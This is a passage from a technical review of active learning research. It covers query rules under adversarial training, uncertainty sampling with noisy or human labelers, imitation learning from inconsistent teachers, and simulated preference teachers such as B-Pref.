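| DFAL (easiest to push across the boundary) | 98.4 / 52.5 | 81.8 / 23.2 | 78.1 / 35.5 |
| DRE (their repair) | 98.6 / 67.7 | 81.4 / 29.8 | 69.4 / 35.3 |

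In 60 comparisons, covering ten existing selection rules on six test beds, random sampling always gave the more robust network at the end of training. The selection rule had higher clean accuracy in 29 of them, which is the strong form of the trade-off. In the other 31, the rule had lower clean accuracy as well as lower robustness, so those cases reflect a rule that works badly with adversarial training rather than a trade-off.

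The paper's two headline figures come from different methods and datasets. DFAL had the largest gain in clean accuracy, 8.08 percentage points on CIFAR-10, with a loss of only 0.2 points of robustness. The largest loss of robustness, 22.50 points, came from a rule that picks the pictures expected to change the network most. This was a third of the way through training on MNIST, when the rule's clean accuracy was also 3.4 points below that of random sampling. The clearest trade-off is at the end of training on MNIST, where every existing rule gained less than half a point of clean accuracy and lost between 7 and 13 points of robustness.

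Guo and colleagues repeated each experiment three times, and all 180 of their significance tests favored random sampling. Those tests apparently pair points along the same learning curves. Successive points share most of their labels, so the tiny p-values overstate the certainty. The direction of the result is still hard to dismiss, since it holds for every rule on every data set.

### Why random labels did better

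Guo and colleagues suspected that the selection rules produced unrepresentative samples. At each stage they measured how much the distribution of entropy among the selected images differed from that in the remaining pool, then correlated this difference with robustness across the eleven methods. On SVHN the correlation averaged −0.65 and reached −0.84. Correlations were somewhat weaker when they used other measures of uncertainty.

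The correlation has only eleven points, and several of the rules rank pictures by nearly the same score. One of the eleven is random sampling, which has almost no mismatch by construction. The correlation alone therefore can't establish whether the harm comes from the skew toward uncertain pictures or from some other fault that the uncertainty rules share.

DRE (density-based robust sampling with entropy) sorts the pool into 50 bins by entropy and draws pictures at random from each bin in proportion to its size, so the selected set has the same mix of easy and hard pictures as the pool. At the end of training, DRE was more robust than random sampling by 1.1 to 3.8 points on five of the six test beds, and less robust by 0.4 points on the sixth.

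DRE gives every picture about the same chance of selection as random sampling does. It only removes the accidental unevenness of a random draw, which is already small when several hundred pictures are drawn. The 3.84-point gain on MNIST is therefore surprisingly large, and three repetitions are weak evidence for it. The near-equal chances also mean that DRE restores robustness by giving up the preference for informative pictures. Its clean accuracy ranged from 0.7 points below random sampling to 1.4 points above it, so it keeps the robustness of random labels but provides little of the reduction in labelling that motivates active learning.

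*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026), which studies why adversarially trained networks overfit, suggests a possible mechanism. The experimenters shuffled the labels of a set of training pictures that they class as unlearnable for the network, then ran adversarial training. The network still learned to resist attacks on nearly all of these pictures, which it had memorized as noise. If high-entropy pictures are often of this kind, an entropy rule uses its label budget on pictures that teach the network nothing general. That would also explain why, on SVHN, the highest-entropy rule was 3.5 points ahead of random sampling on clean pictures under ordinary training but 10 points behind under adversarial training. The shuffling experiment did not involve a query rule, though, so the link is a conjecture.

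The advantage of random labels may also depend on starting with few labels. Guo and colleagues also took networks that had already had adversarial training on the full training set and added a small number of extra pictures. On Fashion-MNIST, random selection produced the least robust network of all the methods. Its score fell from 34.1 to 28.4 percent after adding 4 percent of the available pictures, whereas DRE raised the score to 36.6 percent.

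### Later tests of the same idea

Fajri, Pei and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Active Learning (RoAL)*, report a ranking that seems to contradict Guo's. Their learner combines plain uncertainty sampling with elastic weight consolidation, a penalty on changing the network weights that mattered most in earlier rounds. The type of attack changes from round to round, and without the penalty a network tends to lose its resistance to the previous one. Averaged over six data sets, this method was 10.88 percent more robust than DRE. The figure appears to be relative, because the improvement stated for CIFAR-10 is 21.62 percent, which is what a rise from 0.37 to 0.45 would give.

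The penalty is part of their method but not of DRE, so this comparison cannot establish that the query rule caused the gain. A second comparison is more relevant because it keeps the penalty and changes only the rule. In the last round, uncertainty sampling reached a robust accuracy of 0.56, while a rule that picks representative pictures reached 0.33. This conflicts with the view that representative sets make robust networks. However, the comparison did not include random sampling, and the learner had at most 2,400 labels, far fewer than Guo's had on any test bed.

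Selection can improve robustness when the selection rule targets it. *Beyond Uniform Sampling* (2026) studies neural operators, networks that replace physical simulations. Ordinary training gave an error of 3.27 percent on clean inputs and 12.15 percent under attack. Mixing in perturbed inputs lowered the error under attack to 4.53 percent but raised the clean error to 3.97 percent. Active learning that targeted the current model's weaknesses reduced the two errors to 1.74 and 1.69 percent. EffAcTS similarly seeks out difficult robot settings. Part of the gain may come from the kind of inputs the learner added rather than from choosing well among them.

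Uncertainty sampling can also fail by selecting too few of the examples that would correct the classifier. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of telling water birds from land birds. Most photographs of water birds have water in the background, so a classifier can do well by relying on the background. It then mislabels water birds on land with high confidence, and uncertainty sampling skips the photographs that would correct it. The learner on the shelf with a post failed in a similar way, because it never queried the stretch it had wrong.

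One illustration uses two features, one that determines the label and one that is only correlated with it. A linear classifier trained on such data draws a tilted boundary that depends on both features. It confidently misclassifies large regions far from this boundary, so the queries go to uncertain points that it already classifies correctly.

The remedy uses facts recorded with each photograph, such as the camera or the country. The learner averages its uncertainty over all the photographs from each source and queries photographs from the sources with the highest averages. Individual scores are unreliable, but a source full of unusual combinations should still have a higher average. In the paper's experiments, this improved accuracy on the worst-performing group compared with standard query rules. The method depends on at least some sources differing in their combinations of bird and habitat,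 so knowing the country doesn't help if both countries have the same birds in the same habitats.

*The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning* (Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi, 2025) measured how much a user gives up by labeling at random, using three image data sets and 20 repetitions. Active learning improved on random sampling by 1 to 4 percent, averaged over the learning curve, while altering the training images or starting from a pretrained network gave improvements of up to 60 percent. Uncertainty sampling still added a small gain on top of those methods, but rules that seek variety sometimes did no better than random sampling. For a user who expects attacks, a few percent of clean accuracy is a small gain compared with losses like those on MNIST.

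### Wrong labels in hard cases

These experiments all used correct labels. In *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, Uy (2026) tests robustness to the teacher's errors and separates two reasons, mixed together in earlier comparisons, why wrong labels might hurt uncertainty sampling more than random sampling. The first, which Uy calls exposure, is that uncertainty sampling may collect more wrong labels because it asks where people err most. The second, location, is that the wrong labels it collects may do more harm because of where they lie. A second opinion on hard cases would reduce exposure, while a location effect would be a reason to change the query rule.

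Both learners used logistic regression, which separates two classes with a straight boundary. The three data sets cover breast tumors (569 cases), banknotes (1,372) and events recorded by the MAGIC gamma-ray telescope (19,020). Each run began with 20 labels known to be correct and added five at a time up to 120. Uy repeated this for 100 random splits of the data, and in each split both learners drew from the same set of partly wrong labels.

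To decide which cases were hard, a separate model, a random forest, estimated the probability p of one class for every case. Difficulty is d = 1 − |2p − 1|, which is 0 when the forest is certain and 1 when it is evenly split. The probability of a wrong label is then

$$q = \rho + \gamma\,(d - \bar d),$$

where ρ is the average error rate, d̄ the average difficulty, and γ a slope that keeps q below 0.45. If ρ is 0.1 and the average difficulty 0.3, γ is also 0.3, so the easiest cases have a 1 percent chance of a wrong label and the hardest 31 percent. For comparison, Uy also ran uniform noise, with the same chance ρ everywhere.

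With correct labels, uncertainty sampling beat random selection on all three data sets, by 1.77 points on tumors, 1.45 on banknotes and 1.09 on MAGIC. These are differences in balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, over the range from 20 to 120 labels. In a longer run on the tumor data, the lead peaked at 2.47 points with 35 labels and fell to 0.27 points at 400.

On the tumor data, hard-case noise reduced this lead by 0.84 to 1.26 points more than uniform noise did at every average error rate from 2.5 to 20 percent, a large part of the 1.77-point lead. On banknotes and MAGIC, it caused no clear extra reduction at any rate. The average lead did not turn negative on any data set, even with 30 percent of the labels wrong, although on the tumor data it had almost disappeared by the 120th label. The tumor result fits the weak form of the trade-off, and none of the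 three data sets supports the strong form.

Uy then compared the two kinds of noise at equal shares of wrong labels. For each data set and error rate, Uy measured the share of wrong labels that uncertainty sampling had collected under hard-case noise, then gave the same learner uniform noise that produced the same share. If the location of wrong labels matters, hard-case noise should still do more damage. None of the 24 comparisons showed this after correction for multiple testing. Two on MAGIC showed the opposite, with hard-case noise doing 1.38 and 1.89 points less damage, possibly because logistic regression reacts more strongly to a wrong label deep inside a class than to one near the boundary. Uy did not test any explanation.

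Three features of the experiment may explain why this seems at odds with the binary search on the shelf, where one wrong answer near the middle ruined the result. Logistic regression refits to all its labels after every batch and discards nothing, so later answers can outweigh a mistake. The 20 correct starting labels also protect it early on, when wrong answers mislead an active learner most. The matching covers only the final share of wrong labels, not when they arrived.

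On the MAGIC data, uncertainty sampling had a drawback even when the labels were correct. The task is to pick out gamma rays from a background of other particles, and mistaking background for a gamma ray is the more serious error. Uncertainty sampling improved final balanced accuracy by 1.12 points. But when Uy set the cutoff so that at most 1 percent of the background passed as gamma rays, the share of real gamma rays the model detected was 3.20 points lower. At a limit of 10 percent, it was 9.23 points lower. Uncertainty sampling concentrates its labels around the default cutoff, so the model may be worse at ranking cases further away, and a stricter cutoff relies on that ranking.

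### Labelers who always fail on the hardest cases

Ahadi, Winograd and colleagues (2025) found in *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* that uncertainty sampling did worse than random sampling. They simulated a group of labelers with accuracies a between 0.5 and 0.95. In the simpler of two versions, the noise on a label is e(1 − a), where e is the entropy of the learner's prediction. The label is wrong if the noise is at least 0.2 and correct otherwise.

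Under that rule, the number for a labeler with an accuracy of 0.6 reaches 0.2 when e is 0.5. In a task with two classes, this happens when the classifier gives the less likely class a probability of about 20 percent. The labeler gets every case at or above that probability wrong and every easier case right. A labeler with an accuracy above about 0.71 never errs.

With labelers assigned at random, entropy sampling scored below random sampling on four of five data sets. On a set of emails, its F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses, was 0.879, against 0.904 for random sampling. The paper's text gives all five, but in its results entropy sampling is slightly ahead on a set of radar signals. Under the second, harsher noise formula, entropy sampling was behind on three of the five. No run used correct labels, so we can't tell how far ahead entropy sampling would have been without the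 noise.

The result changed with data from real people, where entropy sampling beat random sampling, 0.671 to 0.650. The data came from a music task in which 44 paid online workers had labeled 700 clips by genre, each worker labeling a small share of the clips. Ahadi and colleagues used the real answers where they existed and generated the other nine tenths from a noise model fitted to the workers' behavior.

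| Experiment | Which cases are hard | Chance of a wrong label there | Uncertainty sampling against random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uy | Those that a separate, fixed model finds uncertain | Below 45 percent | Ahead on average on all three data sets |
| Ahadi and colleagues, simulated labelers | Those that the learner itself finds uncertain | 100 percent for weak labelers | Behind on four of five data sets, or three of five |
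| Ahadi and colleagues, music clips | Uncertain for the learner, with noise fitted to real workers | Varies by worker | Ahead |

Two differences probably account for most of the disagreement. First, Uy's noise is bounded, so each answer is still more likely to be right than wrong. Once the chance of error exceeds one half, answers mislead on average, and a rule that selects those queries collects more misleading answers. Second, the simulated labelers err exactly where the learner is currently uncertain, so the noise moves with the queries. In Uy's design, the hard cases are fixed and may only partly overlap with the cases the learner is uncertain about.

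Ahadi and colleagues propose a remedy, OLAS, which sends the most uncertain cases to the most accurate labelers and skips a case if the expected noise exceeds a limit. It had the highest score in nine of the ten combinations of data set and noise formula, sometimes by a wide margin. In these simulations, however, the limit was 0.2, also the threshold at which a label became wrong, so OLAS could avoid nearly every wrong label. Ahadi and colleagues acknowledge that the two values are linked. On the music clips, OLAS scored 0.682, slightly below the 0.690 for entropy sampling with the best available labeler for each case.

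Majority voting, the standard way to correct independent errors, did worst on the music clips, with a score of 0.577. Repeated votes on the same clip use up the budget, so the learner gets labels for far fewer different clips. The shelf example had only ten questions, few enough to repeat within the budget.

### Querying around suspect labels

A query rule can also respond to noise by picking another example near a suspect label. *Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator* (Shafir, Hacohen and Weinshall, 2025) starts from rules that spread a small number of labels so that every picture has a labeled one nearby. A wrong label is especially harmful under these rules because it represents all the pictures around it, and the rule will not pick from that area again. The paper's method, NAS, checks the labels after each batch. In the simplest version, it trains several linear classifiers on parts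 of the labeled set and marks a label as suspect if fewer than half of them agree with it. The area around a suspect label then counts as uncovered, and the rule picks another picture from it.

NAS does not query the suspect picture again, because the same person would probably repeat the mistake. It uses the neighbor-voting idea from the theory of persistent noise, but relies on a fallible filter instead of a proof. Across several data sets and noise rates, NAS mostly improved on the rules it extends, even when the experimenters gave both methods a perfect filter. On a large set of clothing pictures, though, the filter's estimate of the share of wrong labels was wrong, and the experimenters had to supply the known rate of 38 percent.

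Shafir and colleagues also examined where human labeling errors occur, using pictures from 100 classes. Human labelers had mislabeled 40.2 percent of the pictures. A classifier using only neighboring pictures could tell right labels from wrong ones about 65 percent of the time. Shafir and colleagues compare this with 50 percent and conclude that errors cluster. But calling every label correct would be right 59.8 percent of the time, so the evidence for clusters is weaker than they suggest. If errors do cluster, a rule that keeps returning to a suspect area wastes queries there. A variant of NAS that lowers the priority of such areas did slightly better on these labels.

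### From classifiers to policies

A policy's actions affect which states it reaches next, so a small difference in accuracy can matter more for a policy than for a classifier. If a task takes 50 correct decisions in a row, raising the accuracy of each from 98 to 99 percent raises the chance of success from 36 to 61 percent. Active learning improved accuracy by about one percentage point in these experiments, and a similar gain could help a policy much more. Losses of accuracy under disturbance compound in the same way, unless the policy has learned to recover from its errors.

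DRE's fix does not transfer directly to a policy, because it needs a fixed pool that resembles the test cases. The nearest substitute is the set of states from the policy's own recent runs. Choosing states to match the distribution of entropy in those runs would be close to STAGGER's random choice, and neither method would add states that the policy reaches only when pushed.

Uy's finding about the location of wrong answers also cannot be safely applied to policy learning. Balanced accuracy counts every error within a class equally, wherever it lies, but in the cliff-driving task a wrong action at the edge is fatal, and a person may hesitate there. The matching procedure would need little change. An experiment could give the same policy learner equally many wrong answers, placed at random in one condition and in hard states in the other, and compare the returns.

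A policy has an advantage over a classifier because its confident mistakes can cause visible failures. A robot arm that is confidently wrong about a grasp drops the mug, whereas a classifier that mistakes a water bird for a land bird because of the background gets no sign of its error. ThriftyDAgger can learn from failures like the dropped mug to request help even in states where the policy's uncertainty is low, provided that the robot encounters those states during training.

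## Experiments on imitation with uncertain and human teachers

If teachers lift a mug by the handle half the time and by the rim the other half, a robot arm that imitates them perfectly will give each grasp a probability of one half. This is the highest possible uncertainty between two actions, so an arm that queries its teachers whenever its uncertainty exceeds a threshold will keep asking about the mug throughout training, even after it has learned both grasps. *Active Imitation Learning from Multiple Non-Deterministic Teachers* (2020) analyzes this problem and measures how many extra queries it causes.

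### Three sources of uncertainty

The paper measures uncertainty about the action a in state s by its entropy H, and splits the total into three parts. Write π for the policy of whichever teacher answers, ω for the parameters of the learner's model, and I for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Then

$$H[a \mid s] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\omega,\pi}\,H[a \mid \pi, s]}_{\text{each teacher's randomness}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\omega}\,I[a;\pi \mid \omega, s]}_{\text{disagreement between teachers}} + \underbrace{I[a;\omega \mid s]}_{\text{the model's ignorance}}.$$

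A teacher's randomness, disagreement between teachers, or the learner's ignorance can each account for all the uncertainty. A single teacher who grasps a mug by the handle or the rim with equal probability adds one bit of randomness. Two teachers, one who always grasps the handle and one who always grasps the rim, add one bit of disagreement. A learner with no labels for this kind of mug has one bit of ignorance if its candidate models are evenly split between "always the handle" and "always the rim". A threshold on total uncertainty gives the same result in all three cases, although more labels reduce only the ignorance.

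The obvious remedy is to put the threshold on ignorance alone, but estimating ignorance takes many samples because the learner has to average over many plausible models and, within each, over many possible teachers. With too few samples, the estimate mostly reflects disagreement between teachers. In one experiment, the estimated ignorance rose during training when it should have fallen, and correcting this took 50 samples on a grid of only 25 cells.

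The paper's own method, APIL (Active Performance-Based Imitation Learning), predicts progress instead of measuring uncertainty. Each time the teacher answers a query, it also reports the distance to the goal. After an episode, the software works backward through the run, marking a state "continue" if the run later reached the goal or at least halved the remaining distance, and "query" otherwise. A second network learns to predict these marks and decides when to query in the next episode. Since both grasps get the mug onto the shelf, the learner should soon stop asking about the mug.

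### What an inconsistent teacher costs

The first experiment is an extreme case in which the best policy never asks the teacher. An agent crosses a 5-by-5 grid from the top left to the bottom right, moving only right or down, so it always arrives after eight steps. APIL learned not to ask with every type of teacher. An agent using a rule based on the teacher's randomness kept asking when the teacher chose at random, and one using a rule based on disagreement kept asking when two teachers had different habits.

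The second experiment, R2R, is much harder. An agent follows a written instruction through photo-realistic models of homes and succeeds if it stops within three meters of the right place. The teachers are programs that pick from an ordered list of reference actions. A fixed teacher always gives the first action on the list, except that the second teacher in a differing pair always gives the last. A random teacher picks an action at random. The experimenters tuned the thresholds so that all the rules produced queries about equally often with a single fixed teacher, then kept the same thresholds for the other teachers. The table gives the query rate and then the success rate, in percent.

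| Query rule | One fixed teacher | One random teacher | Two identical random teachers | Two different fixed teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger (asks at every step) | 100 / 35.2 | 100 / 35.1 | 100 / 32.8 | 100 / 34.5 |
| Randomness | 30.5 / 29.2 | 38.9 / 30.4 | 38.3 / 33.9 | 32.4 / 33.0 |
| Randomness plus disagreement | 27.1 / 29.6 | 39.0 / 29.8 | 38.4 / 32.2 | 34.5 / 33.8 |
| Predicted error | 29.0 / 34.2 | 31.1 / 34.9 | 30.9 / 33.1 | 32.2 / 31.0 |
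| APIL | 27.8 / 35.2 | 29.6 / 34.6 | 29.7 / 36.9 | 29.6 / 35.7 |

Random teachers raised the query rate of the randomness rule by about 8 points and that of the combined rule by 11 to 12, although the paper's text gives 8 for both. APIL's rate rose by only 2 points. With the combined rule, a budget of 10,000 queries would last about 36,900 steps with the fixed teacher but 25,600 with the random one.

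Both uncertainty rules succeeded slightly more often with random teachers than with the fixed one, and APIL's lead over them was largest, at about 6 points, with the single fixed teacher. The teacher's randomness therefore increased the number of queries without lowering success rates, and APIL's higher success rate must have another cause. One possible cause is that APIL's query rule is trained on the distance to the goal, which the uncertainty rules do not use. The paper gives no error bars for these figures, so differences of a point or two mean little.

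These experiments varied the teacher's consistency but not its error rate, and they did not disturb the agent during the tests. They also lack a baseline that queries the teacher at a random 30 percent of steps. An inconsistent teacher cannot raise that baseline's query rate, so the uncertainty rules probably lose part of their advantage over it, as the weak form of the trade-off predicts.

### A cheap labeler and an expensive one

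*Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (Brantley, Sharaf and Daumé, 2020) studies a learner that can get each label from an expert or from a heuristic that requires no expert effort but is often wrong. The tasks are finding names in English sentences, finding key phrases in scientific text, and tagging Greek words by part of speech. The learner labels one word at a time, and its earlier labels are part of the state. For names, the heuristic is a set of rules that uses lists of known names. In a sentence that begins "After completing his Ph.D., Ellis worked at Bell Labs", it labels "Ph.D." as a person and misses "Ellis".

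The algorithm, LEAQI, first decides whether to collect a label. It does so with probability b/(b + z), where z is the gap in score between its best and second-best labels and b is a setting. It therefore always collects one when the two are tied, and half the time when z equals b. When it does, a second classifier predicts whether the expert would disagree with the heuristic. LEAQI asks the expert for a label if the classifier predicts disagreement, and otherwise trains on the heuristic's label.

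The second classifier gets feedback on only one kind of mistake. If it calls the expert needlessly, the expert's label matches the heuristic's, which reveals the mistake. If it wrongly predicts agreement, the expert isn't called and the heuristic's error stays in the training data. LEAQI therefore calls the expert in some cases where the classifier predicts agreement. The basic probability of such a check is √((m+1)/t), where t is the number of comparable cases the expert has labeled so far and m is the number the classifier got wrong. With 3 mistakes in 100 cases, LEAQI checks 20 percent of the time, and with 24 mistakes, 50 percent.

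Brantley and colleagues report that LEAQI needed significantly fewer expert labels than a passive learner and was about as accurate or better. Both the second classifier and the spot checks contributed to this reduction. The expert was a program that gave the true labels, so all the noise came from the heuristics. The experimenters did not vary the heuristics' error rates step by step. Mistakes in labeling text also do little harm, because a wrong label lowers the score by only one word's share and breaks nothing. Counting expert labels also understates a person's work, because someone who labels a single word still has to read the sentence around it.

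### People labeling what a robot did

The teachers in those experiments were all programs. In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) had ten Berkeley students teach a real robot arm to separate one object from a cluster of four. An attempt succeeded if any object's center ended up at least 10 cm from the centers of the others.

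Each student first steered the arm through 20 demonstrations with a game controller. The experiment then compared two ways of adding 40 more runs. In one, the student gave more demonstrations. In the other, which follows DAgger, the trained policy moved the arm while a camera recorded it. The student then watched the video at half speed and used a mouse to mark how the arm should have moved. Each student did both, and the order varied between students. The experiment trained a neural network on each set of 60 runs and tested it on 30 new arrangements of the objects.

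Policies trained only on demonstrations succeeded about 60 percent of the time, and policies trained partly on corrections about 40 percent. This reverses the usual ranking, in which DAgger outperforms behavior cloning.

The most likely reason is that people are bad at labeling movements after the fact. Someone steering the arm immediately sees what each command does and adjusts the next one, while someone labeling a video has to imagine the effect of a command that the arm never carried out. To test this, Laskey and colleagues asked five of the students to demonstrate the task and then reproduce their own commands in the labeling program. The correlation between the original commands and the labels was 0.60 for rotating the arm and 0.22 for extending it. The extension labels therefore account for only about 5 percent of the variation in the commands the students had given minutes earlier.

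The other explanation is that the states were harder. The half-trained policies took the arm to places where it had to back up or change direction sharply, which a competent demonstration rarely requires. Policies trained with corrections had larger errors on held-out labels, 3.4 mm against 2.1 mm for extension and 0.014 against 0.009 radians for rotation. Either explanation could account for this, because inconsistent labels are hard to predict even in easy states. The differences are also only about 1.3 and 1.6 standard errors, although the paper calls them significant.

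Random errors did not do comparable damage in simulation. On 100 randomly generated grid worlds, with a decision-tree policy and a program as the teacher, demonstrations and corrections worked equally well, even when the program replaced labels with random ones 30 percent of the time. With a less flexible, linear policy and a perfect teacher, corrections worked better. The grid worlds differ from the real task in many ways, but the contrast suggests that human errors are not independent noise. A person who misjudges how the arm will move is likely to misjudge it in the same way in similar states, so more labels from that person will not average the error out.

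DAgger can also fail with a perfect teacher. Laskey and colleagues prove this with a three-step task and a learner that can only go left at every step or right at every step. Going left is better, but an attempt to go left at the start slips to the right with probability 1/4, and on that side the teacher's label is "right" at both remaining steps. If enough of the initial demonstrations slip, "right" labels outnumber "left" ones and the learner goes right. Every later run then adds one "left" label and two "right" labels, so the learner keeps going right. The probability of this is 25 percent after one demonstration and 0.4 percent after four. Collecting more demonstrations would fix this, since three in four contain only "left" labels, and so would using a policy that can choose different directions in different states.

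According to Gao and colleagues, corrections help only if they are accurate and cover the failures that matter. The students' corrections covered the robot's failures but were not accurate. This result is not evidence against every way of getting labels for the learner's own states, because in HG-DAgger the person takes the controls and sees the effect of each command, and with noise injection the person steers throughout. The experiment had no query rule, because the students labeled whole runs, and no disturbance, because the test arrangements came from the same distribution as the training ones.

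The result is still a reason for caution about query rules that, like CRSAIL, collect queries during a run and ask the teacher afterwards. A person labeling CRSAIL's queries would have to judge states chosen because they are unfamiliar, without feeling how the robot responds.

### Learning a person's habits

If people's errors follow a pattern, software may be able to learn the pattern and remove it. Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay (2021) proposed this in *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings*, in reply to the study with the Berkeley students. They showed 34 people twelve prerecorded runs in a driving simulator, in which a car was supposed to reach a ball. The participants turned a steering wheel the way they thought the car should turn, but the wheel did not control the car. A path planner supplied the correct steering angle at each moment.

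MIND MELD is a network that predicts how far each of a person's labels is from the correct steering angle. Its inputs are the person's labels over a short period and an embedding, which is a set of numbers that describes the person. The embeddings correlated at −0.69 with the tendency to turn the wheel too far or not far enough, and at 0.70 with the tendency to react late or early. On a run the network had not trained on, its corrections improved the labels by 63 percent. With artificial demonstrators, the improvement was 61 percent on the calibration runs and 55 percent on new ones.

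Repeating the question would not fix such habits. If a person reacts 0.3 seconds late and the software stores ten labels per second, every label belongs to the state three steps earlier. A majority vote among seven equally late answers would be just as late. Shifting the labels back three steps solves the problem if someone has measured the delay.

Measuring it takes calibration runs with known correct answers, which in this study came from a planner that could already do the task. The method also assumes that there is one best solution and that a person's habits carry over from one task to another. Schrum and colleagues say their results show better learning outcomes as well as better labels, but they did not train a policy, and they list the comparison with DAgger and behavior cloning as future work. The study therefore shows that much of the error in people's corrections is systematic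 and removable, but not that removing it would close the 20-point gap.

### Query rules since 2025

CRSAIL queries the teacher based only on how novel a state is, so two teachers who disagree about what to do cannot keep it querying once it has enough labels from nearby states. This follows from the design, and Firouzkouhi and colleagues did not test it with inconsistent teachers. They used policies trained on each task by reinforcement learning as teachers, and did not vary the teacher's error rate or disturb the robot.

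Two of these teachers were imperfect, however. The one that balanced a double pendulum succeeded 90 percent of the time, and the one that controlled the hopping robot usually fell after a few hops. CRSAIL also saved the fewest queries compared with DAgger on the hopper. Firouzkouhi and colleagues say this is because the teacher's runs there mix successful and failing behavior, which makes novelty a less useful guide. This hints that a novelty rule works less well with a poor teacher, but the hopper differs from the other tasks in too many ways to be sure.

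A policy that queries its teacher too rarely can fall short of the teacher's level. The parameter α sets the query threshold and is roughly the share of the first cloned policy's states that would trigger a query. When the task was to push a cylinder to a target, only 60 to 80 percent of runs reached the teacher's level with α at 0.5, but all of them did with α at 0.91 or higher. Even with a high α, the query rate can fall over time, because the policy soon spends most of its time near labeled states.

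Requiring nine labeled neighbors instead of one before CRSAIL stops asking made little difference. The number might matter a great deal with a noisy teacher, because several nearby labels can outvote a wrong one. If one neighbor is enough, a single wrong answer can stop CRSAIL from asking about the states around it. A test with a consistent teacher cannot show the benefit of requiring more neighbors, so the result is not a reason to choose a small number when the teacher is human.

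In *ASKDAGGER*, Luijkx, Ajanović and colleagues (2025) make the teacher's job easier by showing what the robot plans to do. When the robot is unsure, it marks on a camera image where it plans to pick something up and where it will put it. The teacher can approve the plan or enter the right action instead. If the plan is wrong but would have fulfilled a different instruction, the teacher can also name that instruction. For example, if the robot was told to pack the triangle but plans to pack the star, the teacher can turn the plan into a usable demonstration by labeling it "pack the star".

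In an assembly task with a real arm, approving a plan took 3.7 seconds on average and entering the right action took 7.0. The robot needed about 33 seconds for everything else, so a complete demonstration took 37 seconds when the teacher approved a plan and 40 when the teacher entered the action. Naming another instruction took about 8 seconds and required no robot movement. The teaching effort the method saves therefore depends on whether the teacher has to wait for the robot. If all three kinds of answer count as equal effort, ASkDAgger took the most effort to train on the standard tasks, though it still did best on unfamiliar objects.

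The user can specify what share of the robot's failures should trigger a query, for instance 90 percent. As with LEAQI's second classifier, the robot does not learn about failures in cases where it did not ask. ASkDAgger therefore adds some queries at random and estimates the likely outcome of the cases nobody checked. Without this estimate, a target of 90 percent produced queries for only 63 percent of failures in a test on handwritten digits. The random queries also catch some of the confident mistakes that uncertainty sampling skips.

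On four simulated tasks, ASkDAgger matched or outperformed ThriftyDAgger and two other active methods, while the teacher entered far fewer actions. Its lead was clearest on objects that no training instruction had mentioned. However, those objects had been on the table during training, and failed plans involving them had supplied demonstrations. In another experiment, the task changed twice during training, and the method adapted faster when it replayed recent and informative demonstrations more often. Both experiments tested changes of task rather than pushes or sensor faults, and in the second the teacher was still available to help.

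The teacher in the simulations was a program that tried each plan and reported whether it worked. Luijkx and colleagues assume high-quality teachers and leave imperfect teachers and studies of how demanding the method is for people to future work. A tired person might approve a bad plan because it is already on the screen. The mistake would enter the training data as a demonstration and raise the robot's apparent success rate, so the robot would ask less often in the mode that aims for a minimum success rate.

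### Demonstrators of unequal skill

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, vary the quality of the teaching. For each of several simulated locomotion tasks, six artificial demonstrators supply 5,000 state-action pairs each, some from a fully trained policy and the rest from an early, weak version of it. A demonstrator's skill is the share of its pairs that come from the trained policy, which ranges from 0.1 to 0.9 in one test and from 0.05 to 0.15 in a harder one. The learner knows which demonstrator supplied each pair, but not how skilled each one is or which pairs are good.

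The method, LEOS-IL, relies on differences in skill between demonstrators. It trains a classifier to guess which demonstrator supplied a pair, because good pairs come disproportionately from skilled demonstrators. If two demonstrators supply equal amounts of data and have skills of 0.9 and 0.1, a good pair comes from the more skilled one 90 percent of the time and a bad pair 10 percent of the time. With skills of 0.15 and 0.05, the figures are 75 and 47 percent, so the source of a pair is a much weaker clue to its quality. LEOS-IL alternates between scoring the pairs and estimating each demonstrator's skill from the scores. It then trains a policy by reinforcement learning to collect high scores, and refines the scores using the policy's own runs.

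The data don't show which of the two groups of pairs is the good one, so the scores can come out reversed. To find out, the learner asks an expert about five pairs, though one would usually be enough. It makes no other queries and doesn't use a query rule to choose these, so the method is not active learning in the usual sense.

On a simulated two-legged walker, LEOS-IL earned an average reward of 3,959 with demonstrators of widely varying skill and 2,962 with uniformly poor ones. The best competing method without access to quality labels earned 1,187 and 1,140, respectively, and a method that received only the good pairs earned 3,703 and 3,533. In the harder test, only 43 to 79 percent of the pairs that LEOS-IL first rated as good were actually good, depending on the task. Refinement raised this share to between 88 and almost 100 percent.

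The experiment is easier for the learner than learning from human teachers would be. Pan and colleagues set one parameter to the true average share of good pairs, which a user would not know. All the bad pairs for a task come from the same early policy. Each demonstrator is equally skilled in every state, whereas people may do worse in unfamiliar ones. The tests measured ordinary reward, without disturbances.

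Combining LEOS-IL with a query rule would not be straightforward. An active learner is meant to use far fewer than 5,000 labels per teacher, which leaves little data for estimating each teacher's skill. It may also send the hardest states to the most accurate teacher, as OLAS does. The classifier could then identify that teacher from the states alone, and LEOS-IL might rate an action as good merely because it came from a hard state.

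## Experiments on preference queries for robots and language models

The Berkeley students were poor at marking how a robot arm should have moved. Comparing two clips is easier, but people still make mistakes, and early experiments on preference learning mostly ignored them. The teacher in those experiments was a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward.

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) replaced this ideal teacher with one that has adjustable faults. In the benchmark's four simulated tasks, a robot learns to walk on two legs (Walker) or four (Quadruped), and a robot arm learns to press a button or sweep an object into a hole. Later work on noisy preferences has used the same teacher.

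### A teacher with adjustable faults

The simulated teacher knows the true reward r of every step. When the learner shows it clips A and B, it declines to answer if both clips earn too little, and calls them equal if their rewards are too close. Otherwise it prefers A with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\beta R_\gamma(A)}}{e^{\beta R_\gamma(A)} + e^{\beta R_\gamma(B)}}, \qquad R_\gamma(A) = \sum_{t=1}^{L} \gamma^{L-t}\, r_t(A),$$

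where L is the number of steps in a clip. Finally, it reverses its answer with probability ε.

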